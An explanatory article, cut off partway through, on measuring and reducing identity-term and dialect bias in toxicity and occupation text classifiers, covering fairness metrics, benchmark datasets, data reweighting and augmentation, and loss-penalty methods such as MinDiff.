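# Reducing Bias in Text Classifiers: Changing the Data, the Training or the Decisions

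## What does it mean for a text classifier to be biased, and where can the bias be corrected?

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and websites use them to find comments abusive enough to hide or send to a human moderator. Researchers usually call a classifier biased if it makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, even if it is right most of the time. Engineers can try to reduce this bias by changing the data the classifier learns from, the way it is trained, or the decisions based on its output.

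### From a text to a decision

Developers train a classifier on examples that people have already labeled. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained one on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Raters had marked whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

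The model turns each text x into a list of numbers, its representation, and computes from that list a single number g(x). A function σ squeezes g(x) into the range between 0 and 1, and the result, f(x) = σ(g(x)), is the text's score. Before training the scores are worthless. Training compares each score with the human label y (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) and computes a penalty, the loss, for which the usual formula is cross-entropy:

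loss = −[ y · log f(x) + (1 − y) · log(1 − f(x)) ]

A toxic comment scored 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total loss, while the same comment scored 0.1 adds 2.3. The training algorithm makes many small adjustments to the model's internal weights, each in the direction that lowers the total. The formula doesn't take groups of people into account. If relying on a particular word lowers the loss, the model will learn to rely on it.

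Dixon and colleagues trained their small neural network only on this task. Later researchers more often took a language model that had already been trained on large amounts of general text and trained it further on the labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared more than a dozen such models, with between 12 million and 400 million adjustable weights. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, but most of the experiments on reducing bias used models of about this size.

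To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to choose a threshold t, and the system then flags every text for which f(x) > t. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless comments but misses more toxic ones. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and criticise the field for using ad hoc cut-offs such as 0.7 and often not reporting them. A score of 0.7 also did not mean a 70% chance of toxicity in any real stream of comments, because Jigsaw had normalised the scores against a set that was half toxic and half harmless.

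### Harmless comments that score as toxic

Early versions of the Wikipedia-trained detector gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports that its baseline model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely.

Dixon and colleagues traced the error to the training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, roughly 58% of the comments containing the word were toxic. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports a similar figure from a direct count, 57.4% of 868 comments. A model that treats the word alone as evidence of toxicity is therefore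 right more often than wrong on the training examples that contain it, and there were too few harmless uses to correct this. Not every identity term (a word that names a group) had this problem. "Atheist" was about as frequent in toxic comments as elsewhere, and "bisexual" was less frequent in them.

Perspective showed the same fault at a much larger scale. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. It is still running in December 2026, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will stay active only until December 31. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access after February and offers no direct help with migration. Perspective will still have influence after it closes because the most used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data that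 Jigsaw released for public competitions, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Detoxify's own documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

The harm such an error does depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues describe a model that scores every comment containing "gay" too high. If the site deletes comments that score above a threshold, it becomes harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish those that pass, harmless comments containing the word may appear sooner than others, which puts people who wrote about something else at a disadvantage. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish "unintended bias", a property of the model, from "unfairness", a property of its use.

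### The group in the text and the group behind it

A text classifier can be biased with respect to the group a text mentions, as in "I am a gay man", or the group its author belongs to. For example, a tweet in African-American English may get a higher toxicity score than the same thought in Standard American English, even if it names no group. Hartmann and colleagues report this pattern for both Perspective and academic classifiers. The mentioned group and the author's group often differ, because people write about groups other than their own, as they do in much abusive text.

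Most research on toxicity deals with the group a text mentions, largely because websites seldom know the race, religion or sexuality of the people who comment. Baldini and colleagues, for example, sorted texts by content because they had no information about who wrote them. A group label, the record of which group a text belongs to, is fairly easy to produce for mentions. A word list is enough to start with, although it misses phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which refer to a group without using any of the listed terms. Dialect is harder to label because it runs through spelling, grammar and vocabulary, so there is often no single word to delete or swap. Websites may also have good reasons not to guess a writer's race from their prose.

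### Measuring the difference

An invented example makes the main measures concrete. Of 10,000 comments, 1,000 mention an identity term and 9,000 do not. A classifier with one threshold for everybody produces these results:

| | Identity term | No identity term |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Toxic comments | 500 | 900 |
| of which flagged | 450 | 720 |
| Harmless comments | 500 | 8,100 |
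| of which flagged | 100 | 405 |
| All flagged comments | 550 | 1,125 |

The classifier gets 9,265 of the 10,000 comments right, an accuracy of nearly 93%, but its errors are unevenly distributed. Harmless comments with an identity term make up about 6% of all harmless comments but a fifth of those wrongly flagged (100 of 505).

In the formulas below, A is 1 if the comment mentions an identity term, Y is 1 if the comment is actually toxic, and Ŷ is 1 if the classifier flags it. Each is 0 otherwise. P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that".

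**Demographic parity** holds when the classifier flags each group's texts at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

In the example, the flagging rates are 550/1,000 = 55% and 1,125/9,000 = 12.5%, a gap of 42.5 percentage points. Most of this gap reflects a real difference between the groups. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap of 40 points, because 50% of the comments in the first group and 10% in the second are toxic. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to demographic parity for this reason, and also because it permits careful decisions for one group and careless ones for the other as long as the percentages match. If a moderator enforced parity by flagging 14% of each group, which is the overall share of toxic comments, at least 360 of the 500 toxic comments with an identity term would stay up. Many of those would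 presumably be attacks on the group the term refers to.

**Equalized odds**, which Hardt and his co-authors proposed instead, compares the groups only after separating toxic from harmless texts:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

With y = 1, the formula compares true positive rates, the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches. The rate is 90% (450/500) for comments with an identity term and 80% (720/900) for the rest. With y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the share of harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags, which are 20% (100/500) and 5% (405/8,100). The gaps are 10 and 15 percentage points, so the classifier violates both conditions of equalized odds. Both rates are higher for comments with an identity term, which is usually a sign that the classifier's scores are too high for that group overall. Researchers summarize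 the two gaps as one number in different ways. Baldini and colleagues report the larger gap, here 15 points, while the toolkit that Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) describe in *AI Fairness 360* offers the average, here 12.5. For this reason alone, figures from different papers are often not comparable.

**Equal opportunity** is a weaker condition. It covers only the error rate that decides who gets the favourable outcome. Hardt and his co-authors had loans in mind, where the favourable outcome is a positive decision, and so they equalised true positive rates. For a comment the favourable outcome is to stay up, so what counts is how often harmless comments get taken down:

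P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0)

That is the 15-point gap between 20% and 5%. A developer can easily get this wrong by copying the loan formula while coding "toxic" as the positive class. The developer would then report the 10-point gap in true positive rates, which measures how well the classifier protects readers rather than whom it silences. The abbreviation "EO" adds to the confusion because Baldini and colleagues use it for equalized odds, while others use it for equality of opportunity.

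A classifier that flags nothing satisfies every condition so far, and in the example it would be 86% accurate. Measures of bias therefore mean little unless accuracy, or preferably the true positive rate, is reported with them. They also depend on the human labels being correct. If raters mistook harmless African-American English for abuse, a classifier that reproduced their mistakes could score well on equalized odds.

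**Counterfactual fairness** concerns single texts instead of rates. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined it for decisions about people. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have had the same distribution had that person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changing accordingly:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

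Here X stands for the person's other observed features, U for background factors that nobody observes, and A←a′ for setting the group to a′ by intervention. Using this definition takes a model of what causes what, which hardly anybody has for language. Garg and colleagues replaced it with something a programmer can run. They take a text x, swap its identity terms to produce a set of variants Φ(x), and require that the score barely move:

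|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, for every variant x′ in Φ(x)

For their pair of sentences about gay and straight people the difference is 0.96, close to the largest possible.

We cannot tell from the counts in the invented example whether the classifier meets this condition. If another identity term replaced the original, all 100 harmless comments might pass, or none might if swearing had raised their scores. A classifier could also meet the condition by giving "gay" and "straight" identical scores, both too high, while the gap between 20% and 5% remained. Conversely, Garg and colleagues show that when two terms occur in different contexts, a model can have equal error rates on real comments and still go wrong when someone swaps the terms.

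Some pairs should not get similar scores. "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight," so a rule that forces their scores together would protect the more vulnerable group less. Garg and colleagues expected such pairs to be rarer among harmless comments, so they focused their analysis on those comments.

All the rates above, and the gaps between them, depend on the threshold t. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes measures based directly on the scores. One is the probability that a random harmless comment about a group scores lower than a random toxic comment from the rest of the data. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. On simple test sentences, this probability was 0.43 for "homosexual" and 0.57 for "gay" with the first version of Perspective's toxicity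 model. With a later version, for which Jigsaw had added training data to counter the bias, it was 0.91 and 0.84.

Error rates are also less precise for small groups. A measured false positive rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way if the sample is 500 harmless comments, and about 11 points if it is 50. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that audits based on single figures raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes using statistical tests instead.

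### Three datasets

Much of the research on reducing bias in text classifiers uses the same few collections of text, and the meaning of "group" differs between them.

Civil Comments, released by Borkan and colleagues, holds about 1.8 million comments from online forums, 8% of them toxic. Some 450,000 of the comments have labels recording which genders, religions, ethnicities, sexual orientations and disabilities they refer to, so a comment's group is the one it mentions. Toxicity rates vary widely between groups, with 28% of the comments that refer to homosexuality being toxic, compared with 14% of those that refer to women. Many papers call this dataset "Jigsaw", after a competition that used it, but it is easily confused with the dataset of some 160,000 Wikipedia comments from an earlier Jigsaw competition.

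Bias in Bios contains short biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) reports 397,340 biographies, from crawls made between 2014 and 2018. The classifier predicts which of 28 occupations a person has, and the groups are defined by the person's gender. The favourable outcome is being classified in one's actual occupation, so equal opportunity means equal true positive rates between genders, as with loans.

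Moji is a dataset of tweets in African American English or Standard American English. The task is to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the dialect serves as the group label. Of the three datasets, only Moji has group labels that concern the person who wrote the text.

### Three places to intervene

Bias in the data passes into the model during training and from there into decisions, and engineers can intervene before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training examples, for instance by adding harmless comments that contain the word "gay". In-processing changes the training objective or procedure, for instance by adding a loss term that penalizes unequal scores. Post-processing keeps the trained model as it is but changes how its scores become decisions, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group.

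This way of sorting methods came from data mining, where the typical dataset was a table of loan applicants, rather than from research on language. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) showed in *Discrimination-aware data mining* that deleting the column with the protected attribute does not guarantee fair rules, because other columns can reveal the same information. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), they corrected discriminatory rules in a classifier that had already been trained, which is post-processing, though not under that name. Methods that altered the data or the learning algorithm appeared in 2009 and 2010. By 2016 the division was standard teaching material. The conference tutorial *Algorithmic Bias* (2016) drew a chain from data through algorithm and model to decision and marked the three interventions along it. In 2018 Bellamy and colleagues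 at IBM built their toolkit around the same three interventions.

Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, counted 341 publications on bias mitigation methods for tabular data. In-processing appears in 212 of them, pre-processing in 123 and post-processing in 56, with some publications using more than one.

The approaches differ in the access they require. Pre-processing requires access to the training data and the ability to retrain the model. In-processing also requires control over the training code. Post-processing can work with only the model's scores, so it is the only option for a company that rents someone else's model. However, the method of Hardt and colleagues needs the group label of every new text when the decision is made.

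The boundaries between the three categories are not always clear. Reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others, is the usual disputed case. It changes each example's share in the loss but not the text, so it can be seen as in-processing. Hort and colleagues, like most authors, list it under pre-processing. This is reasonable because the weights come from the data before training begins, and a developer whose software cannot handle weights can get a similar effect by drawing the heavier examples more often, which changes the data. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* instead contrasts its weighting method with "data manipulation" because weighting requires no extra data.

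Methods that remove group information from the representation are even harder to categorize. In adversarial training, a second model is trained to predict the group from the representation, and the main model is trained to prevent this. Hort and colleagues class adversarial learning as pre-processing when it produces a cleaned representation for later use, and as in-processing when it shapes the classifier directly. Other methods, such as nullspace projection, edit the representations that a finished model produces. Baldini and colleagues separate this approach from their own methods, despite its resemblance to post-processing, because the layers that turn a representation into a score must then be retrained. Two papers can therefore report results for much the same technique under different headings, and a claim that "in-processing beats pre-processing" is hard to interpret without knowing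 which methods were included in each category.

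## How does changing the training data reduce bias?

A classifier learns from its training examples how strongly each word is associated with each label. Engineers can weaken a harmful association without changing the model's architecture by adding, removing, repeating or reweighting texts, or by writing altered copies of them.

Suppose the 10,000 comments of the invented example were training data. Of the 1,400 toxic comments 36% contain an identity term, but only 6% of the 8,600 harmless ones do, so a term is about 6.1 times as common among toxic comments. A model that fits these data well will raise the odds of toxicity when it sees one. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give a formula for the size of the shift:

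logit f(x) = logit f\*(x) + λ(g), where λ(g) = log [ P(g | Y = 1) / P(g | Y = 0) ]

Here g is the group, logit p is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and f\*(x) is the score that the rest of the text would justify. If the other words of a comment justify a score of 14%, the overall share of toxic comments, the model gives it 50% with an identity term and 10% without one. The shift λ(g) disappears when a term is equally common in toxic and harmless texts, and most pre-processing methods are designed to make it so. The formula assumes that, among comments with the same label, the rest of the wording does not depend on the group.

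### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues had too few harmless comments containing words such as "gay". Labelling more comments would have been expensive, so they added passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. They had 1,000 of these passages labelled as a check, and 99.5% were harmless.

For each term, Dixon and colleagues added enough passages to bring its toxic share down to that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their network was sensitive to length. In the invented example, lowering the toxic share to 14% would require adding about 2,570 harmless comments to the 1,000 comments that contain an identity term. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages in total, equal to less than 4% of the original data.

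They compared the resulting model with the original and with a control model, for which they had added 4,620 random article passages, and trained each version ten times. The test consisted of 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting 50 identity terms into templates such as "I hate all …". For each term t they took the distance between its false positive rate and the overall rate, and added up the distances:

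Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94, while the control model's total was 77.72. The total for fifty terms cannot exceed 50 in a single run, so these figures must cover all ten training runs. The average distance per term in a single run therefore fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11. The corresponding total for missed toxic sentences also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73, although the added passages were all harmless.

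Performance on ordinary comments barely fell: the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, went from 0.960 to 0.959. Comparison with the control model shows that the extra text alone did not produce the improvement. Still, more than two thirds of the original unevenness remained. Jigsaw used the same technique for a later version of Perspective's toxicity model, and Borkan and colleagues found that it reduced the bias there too but did not eliminate it.

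### Resampling and reweighting

Developers can also rebalance the examples they already have. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, worked with tables of personal data, such as job applications, but their method needs only a group and a label for each example. It compares how often a combination of group g and label y would occur if the two were independent with how often it actually occurs:

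w(g, y) = P(g) P(y) / P(g, y)

During training, each example's loss is multiplied by its weight. In the invented example, 10% of the comments contain an identity term, 14% are toxic, and 5% are both. A toxic comment with an identity term therefore gets the weight 0.10 × 0.14 / 0.05 = 0.28. The full set looks like this:

| | Comments | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity term, toxic | 500 | 0.28 | 140 |
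| Identity term, harmless | 500 | 1.72 | 860 |
| No identity term, toxic | 900 | 1.40 | 1,260 |
| No identity term, harmless | 8,100 | 0.96 | 7,740 |

Both groups now have a weighted toxicity rate of 14% (140 of 1,000 and 1,260 of 9,000). The weights don't change the size of either group or the overall share of toxic comments.

Instead of weighting the comments, a developer can resample them until the real counts match the weighted ones. This means down-sampling two of the four sets, by dropping 360 toxic comments with an identity term and 360 harmless comments without one, and over-sampling the other two by 360 comments each. Over-sampling repeats existing comments, so it adds no new harmless uses of the word "gay" to the training data.

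Kamiran and Calders offer two ways to choose the examples. Uniform sampling picks them at random. Preferential sampling trains a classifier to find the borderline cases, then duplicates or deletes those, on the theory that discrimination is most likely to have affected their labels. Their more drastic method, "massaging", changes the labels. In the invented example, it would relabel 360 toxic comments with an identity term as harmless, and 360 harmless comments without one as toxic. This may be defensible if the original labels record biased hiring decisions, but if the labels are correct, it teaches the classifier to treat abusive comments as harmless.

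The formula for the weights uses only counts, so they may not suit a particular model. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, tested them on 11 tabular datasets with random forests, a type of classifier that combines many decision trees. The weights did not significantly improve the trade-off between fairness and predictive performance compared with equal weights. Weights found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates so far, did better, especially when the goal was demographic parity. However, each search retrained the model for each of 1,000 sets of weights, which would take a lot of computation with a language model.

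### Treating the skew as a sampling error

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* gives a theoretical justification for weighting. It imagines an ideal collection of texts, with distribution Q, in which toxicity is independent of the identity terms z, so that Q(y | z) = Q(y). The real dataset, with distribution P, is a skewed sample from this collection. The central assumption is that a text's chance of entering the sample (S = 1) depends only on its label and its identity terms, and not on anything else in the text x:

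Q(S = 1 | x, y, z) = Q(S = 1 | y, z) > 0

A further assumption is that the selection leaves the frequency of each identity term unchanged. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | z) = Q(S = 1 | y, z) · Q(y) / Q(S = 1)

and the weight that undoes the selection is

w = Q(y) / P(y | z) = Q(S = 1) / Q(S = 1 | y, z)

The more likely a kind of text was to get into the dataset, the less each example of it should count. A weight of 0.28 for toxic comments with an identity term means that they were about 3.6 times as likely to get in as the average text. With these weights, the expected loss on the skewed data equals the expected loss on the ideal collection.

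Nobody knows Q(y), the share of toxic texts in the ideal collection, so the method sets it to the observed share P(y). The weight then becomes P(y) / P(y | z), which is equivalent to Kamiran and Calders' formula. In practice, the two methods differ in how they estimate P(y | z). In the toxicity experiments, z covers dozens of identity attributes and the length of the text, which makes too many combinations to estimate P(y | z) reliably by counting. Instead, a random forest predicts the label from z alone, and only for texts it did not see in training.

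Both main assumptions are open to objection. The selection assumption implies that the harmless comments about gay people in the dataset are typical of such comments in general. They may not be if most of them come from heated arguments. The assumption that toxicity is independent of identity terms describes an ideal that real forums do not meet. On a real forum, a model fitted to the ideal collection will tend to underestimate the risk that comments about frequently attacked groups are toxic.

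The experiments compared weighting with gender swapping on a set of sexist tweets, and with adding harmless texts on two sets of comments. The two columns of differences show the same kind of sum that Dixon and colleagues used, calculated on template sentences and averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Method | False positive differences | False negative differences | AUC on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
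| Sexist Tweets (12,097 texts) | None | 0.147 | 0.204 | 0.920 |
| | Gender swapping | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.911 |
| | Weighting | 0.057 | 0.086 | 0.897 |
| Wikipedia comments (159,686) | None | 7.413 | 3.673 | 0.960 |
| | Added harmless texts | 5.294 | 3.073 | 0.959 |
| | Weighting | 4.798 | 2.491 | 0.956 |
| Civil Comments (1,804,874) | None | 3.088 | 3.317 | 0.928 |
| | Added harmless texts | 0.180 | 3.111 | 0.928 |
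| | Weighting | 0.085 | 2.538 | 0.922 |

The sums are comparable only within a dataset, because the tweets involve two groups and the comments about 50. On both sets of comments, weighting worked at least as well as adding texts and needed no new data, though it lowered the AUC slightly. On the tweets, swapping evened out the errors more than weighting did. On Civil Comments, weighting cut the share of harmless template sentences wrongly flagged from 3.5% to 0.1%, so hardly any difference remained between the terms. The drop in false negative differences on that dataset was not statistically significant. The models were small networks of a type that language models have since replaced, and template sentences are much simpler than real comments.

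### Which quantities to balance

The weights so far make labels independent of groups but leave one group nine times as large as the other. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, distinguish three other targets. A developer can give the groups equal total weight, give them equal weight within each class, or give every combination of group and class the same weight. For the invented example, the weights would be:

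| Target | Identity term, toxic | Identity term, harmless | No term, toxic | No term, harmless | Weighted toxicity rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 50% and 10% |
| Groups within each class | 1.40 | 8.60 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 14% and 14% |
| Groups and classes jointly | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.78 | 0.31 | 50% and 50% |

Balancing group sizes leaves the association between identity terms and toxicity unchanged, while both of the other targets remove it. Joint balancing also gives toxic comments the same total weight as harmless ones, so the model will overestimate toxicity in general unless the developer raises the threshold.

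Han and colleagues also propose balancing the groups only within the favourable class, because equal opportunity applies only to that class. For biographies, this is the same as balancing within every class, because each occupation is the favourable outcome for the people who have it.

They compared the targets on Bias in Bios. Their classifier was a small network on top of BERT, a 2018 language model whose weights they left unchanged. The gap in the table is the root mean square, over the 28 occupations, of the difference between women's and men's true positive rates, in percentage points.

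| Target | Method | Training examples | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Group sizes | Reweighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Group sizes | Down-sampling | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Groups within each class | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Groups within each class | Down-sampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Groups and classes jointly | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
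| Groups and classes jointly | Down-sampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Balancing group sizes had almost no effect. The dataset already contained nearly as many women as men, and the bias came from how they were distributed across occupations.

Joint down-sampling discarded the most data. It cut all 56 combinations of gender and occupation to the size of the smallest, leaving about 90 biographies in each. Joint reweighting kept all the data and achieved the smallest gap, but accuracy fell by 7.6 points, likely because it gives rare occupations as much influence as the common ones that still make up most of the test set.

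Han and colleagues judged down-sampling within classes to be the best compromise. It closed about 40% of the gap and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and training took less than a third of the usual time because it removed six sevenths of the data. Reweighting towards the same target did worse on both the gap and accuracy, which is surprising because it discards no data. Part of the difference may come from tuning, as Han and colleagues chose each model's settings to minimise the gap while keeping accuracy above a set minimum. Reweighting can also make training unstable when a few rare examples have very large weights.

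### Writing counterfactual copies

Unlike reweighting and resampling, which leave the texts as they are, counterfactual data augmentation adds copies in which the group mentioned has changed. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced it with a dictionary of gendered pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". A program copies the training texts, replaces each listed word with its partner, and adds the copies to the originals. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen". When the texts are used to train a classifier, each copy keeps the label of its original.

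If the swaps are complete, each label occurs equally often with both words in a pair, such as "he" and "she", and so does all the surrounding wording. Reweighting can balance only the labels. If women's biographies in some occupation mention different duties from men's, reweighting leaves that difference in place, whereas adding swapped copies attaches the same duties to both genders.

Even simple swaps require some grammatical analysis. "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so the program has to identify its part of speech before it can turn "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of him". The 2018 method also leaves gendered words alone when they refer to a named person, so that it doesn't turn Queen Elizabeth into a king. This exception is a problem because names themselves reveal gender. *It's All in the Name* therefore adds pairs of first names to the dictionary,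 matched by how common they are and how strongly they indicate a gender. It also replaces texts with their swapped versions instead of keeping both. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) uses a trained model to write the copies because no dictionary covers every case.

With more than two groups, swapping identity terms can turn a single text into dozens of variants, many of which make little sense. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022) therefore swaps a term only for others in the same category, such as one religion for another. This reduced bias on two classification tasks without hurting performance.

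Swapping balances identity terms only against each other. In the invented example, adding one swapped copy of each comment with an identity term would give 2,000 such comments, half of them still toxic, compared with 10% of the rest. Counterfactual fairness would improve, but the scores for all the terms could remain too high. A developer would still need weights or additional harmless texts to reduce false positives for all identity terms.

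*TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) compared swapping identity terms with adding texts. Klu and Sethi repeated Dixon and colleagues' experiment on Civil Comments, using a lexicon of 15,123 identity terms and their variants. In one version they used the lexicon to find harmless Wikipedia passages, and in another to generate five counterfactual examples per label. On template sentences, the counterfactual examples gave the highest AUC and the most even results across groups. The Wikipedia passages also made results more even across groups, but with lower performance.

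### Letting a language model write the texts

A language model can make the same kind of change without a dictionary. Matton and colleagues prompt one to alter only the parts of a biography that express gender. They mainly propose editing texts when the classifier is already in use, which often comes close to matching a model fine-tuned on balanced data, their gold standard, but falls short of it. Adding the edited biographies to the training data could make up for combinations of gender and occupation with few real examples.

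It is less clear that these edits work better than plain word swapping. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports a small experiment in which examples written by a language model cut the accuracy gap between the genders from 7.2 to 1.9 percentage points, while simple swapping cut it to 0.7. However, accuracy was higher for both genders with the language model's examples (98.1% for men and 100% for women) than with swapping (about 96% for both).

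Generating entirely new texts with a language model is riskier, because the model's stereotypes can enter the training data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on real biographies from six professions mixed with synthetic ones, whose share ranged from 5% to 50%. Adding biased synthetic biographies raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women at every share tested.

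Li and colleagues deliberately prompted for several kinds of bias, so the experiment does not show how much bias an ordinary prompt would introduce. But they also tried a neutral prompt, which gave no gender cues and did not ask for a balance of genders. The model fine-tuned on the resulting texts produced the largest disparities of all when recommending candidates for hiring. A developer who generates new examples should therefore specify how many to produce for each group and label, and check the texts before training on them. Editing existing texts is probably safer, since most of the content still comes from people.

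### Why balanced data can still produce unequal errors

Much of the bias can remain after the training data is balanced, as results on the Moji tweets show. In the training set used by Han and colleagues, 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. Without correction, the classifier had an accuracy of 71.6% and a gap of 31.0 points between the dialects. Down-sampling to make dialect and sentiment independent only reduced the gap to 23.2 points. Reweighting reduced it to 21.5 points and raised accuracy to 74.0%.

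Balancing sets the shift λ(g) to zero, but the classifier can still be biased if tweets with the same sentiment differ between dialects in ways that affect its predictions. The dialects differ in far more than single words, and their speakers may express happiness differently. A model that learns one set of cues for both dialects can therefore fit one better than the other, even when it is trained on equally many examples of each.

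Another experiment by Han and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave the classifier a shared component and a separate one for each dialect. This design reduced the gap to 13.8 points when combined with reweighting, but increased it to 65.2 without reweighting, because the model used dialect as a clue to sentiment. Using this design also requires knowing the dialect of every new tweet.

A model's earlier training can also matter. Han and colleagues took their representations from DeepMoji, a network already trained on other tweets, and did not change it. If such a network represents one dialect less precisely, rebalancing the later training examples cannot restore the missing detail.

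Similarly, in toxicity detection, harmless comments about a frequently attacked group may quote slurs or describe violence, so more of them will score close to the threshold for being flagged. The classifier can then flag them more often than other harmless comments, even if 14% of the comments about the group and 14% of the other comments in the training data were toxic.

A developer can respond by overcorrecting. When Han and colleagues reversed the skew in Moji slightly, so that 40% of the happy tweets were in African American English instead of 50%, the gap fell to 11.8 points with down-sampling and 11.3 with reweighting, and accuracy hardly changed. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and they picked the 40% mix for its results on the test data, so the figures somewhat overstate the improvement. A developer who wants equal error rates would have to try several mixes and compare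 them on separate validation data.

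## How does changing the learning algorithm reduce bias?

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all training texts. Harmless comments with an identity term make up only 5% of the invented example, so a model can do badly on them and still reach a low average. Most in-processing methods therefore add a penalty to the loss, multiplied by a number λ that the developer chooses:

total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty

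With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. The larger λ is, the more the classification loss can rise for a given reduction in the penalty. The methods differ in what they penalize and in what the developer has to know about the training texts.

| Method | What training minimizes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Average loss + λ × distance between the groups' scores on harmless texts | Group labels for some training texts |
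| Adversarial training | Average loss − λ × loss of a second model that predicts the group | Group labels |
| Loss equalization | Average loss + λ × differences between the groups' losses | Group labels |
| Worst-group training | The largest of the groups' average losses | Group labels |
| Counterfactual logit pairing | Average loss + λ × change in output after swapping identity terms | A list of identity terms |
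| Explanation penalty | Average loss + λ × squared importance of identity terms | A word list, or a program that finds the words |

All six use group information only during training. The finished classifier works from the text alone, so a website does not have to know or guess the group of each new comment.

### Matching the groups' scores

MinDiff, a method from Google, penalizes a classifier for scoring harmless texts from two groups differently. The penalty excludes toxic texts because false positive rates depend only on harmless ones. If harmless comments with and without an identity term have the same distribution of scores, their false positive rates are equal at every threshold.

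An earlier version penalized the correlation between score and group, but zero correlation only makes the average scores equal. Suppose half of one group's harmless comments score 0.1 and half score 0.5, while all of the other group's score 0.3. The averages match, yet a threshold of 0.4 flags half of the first group and nobody in the second. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, therefore replaced the correlation with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions. For two sets of scores A and B, its square is

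MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

where a and a′ run over the scores in A, and b and b′ over those in B. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two scores are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)²/l²), which is 1 for identical scores and close to 0 for scores much further apart than l. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With such a kernel and enough data, as *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022) notes, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

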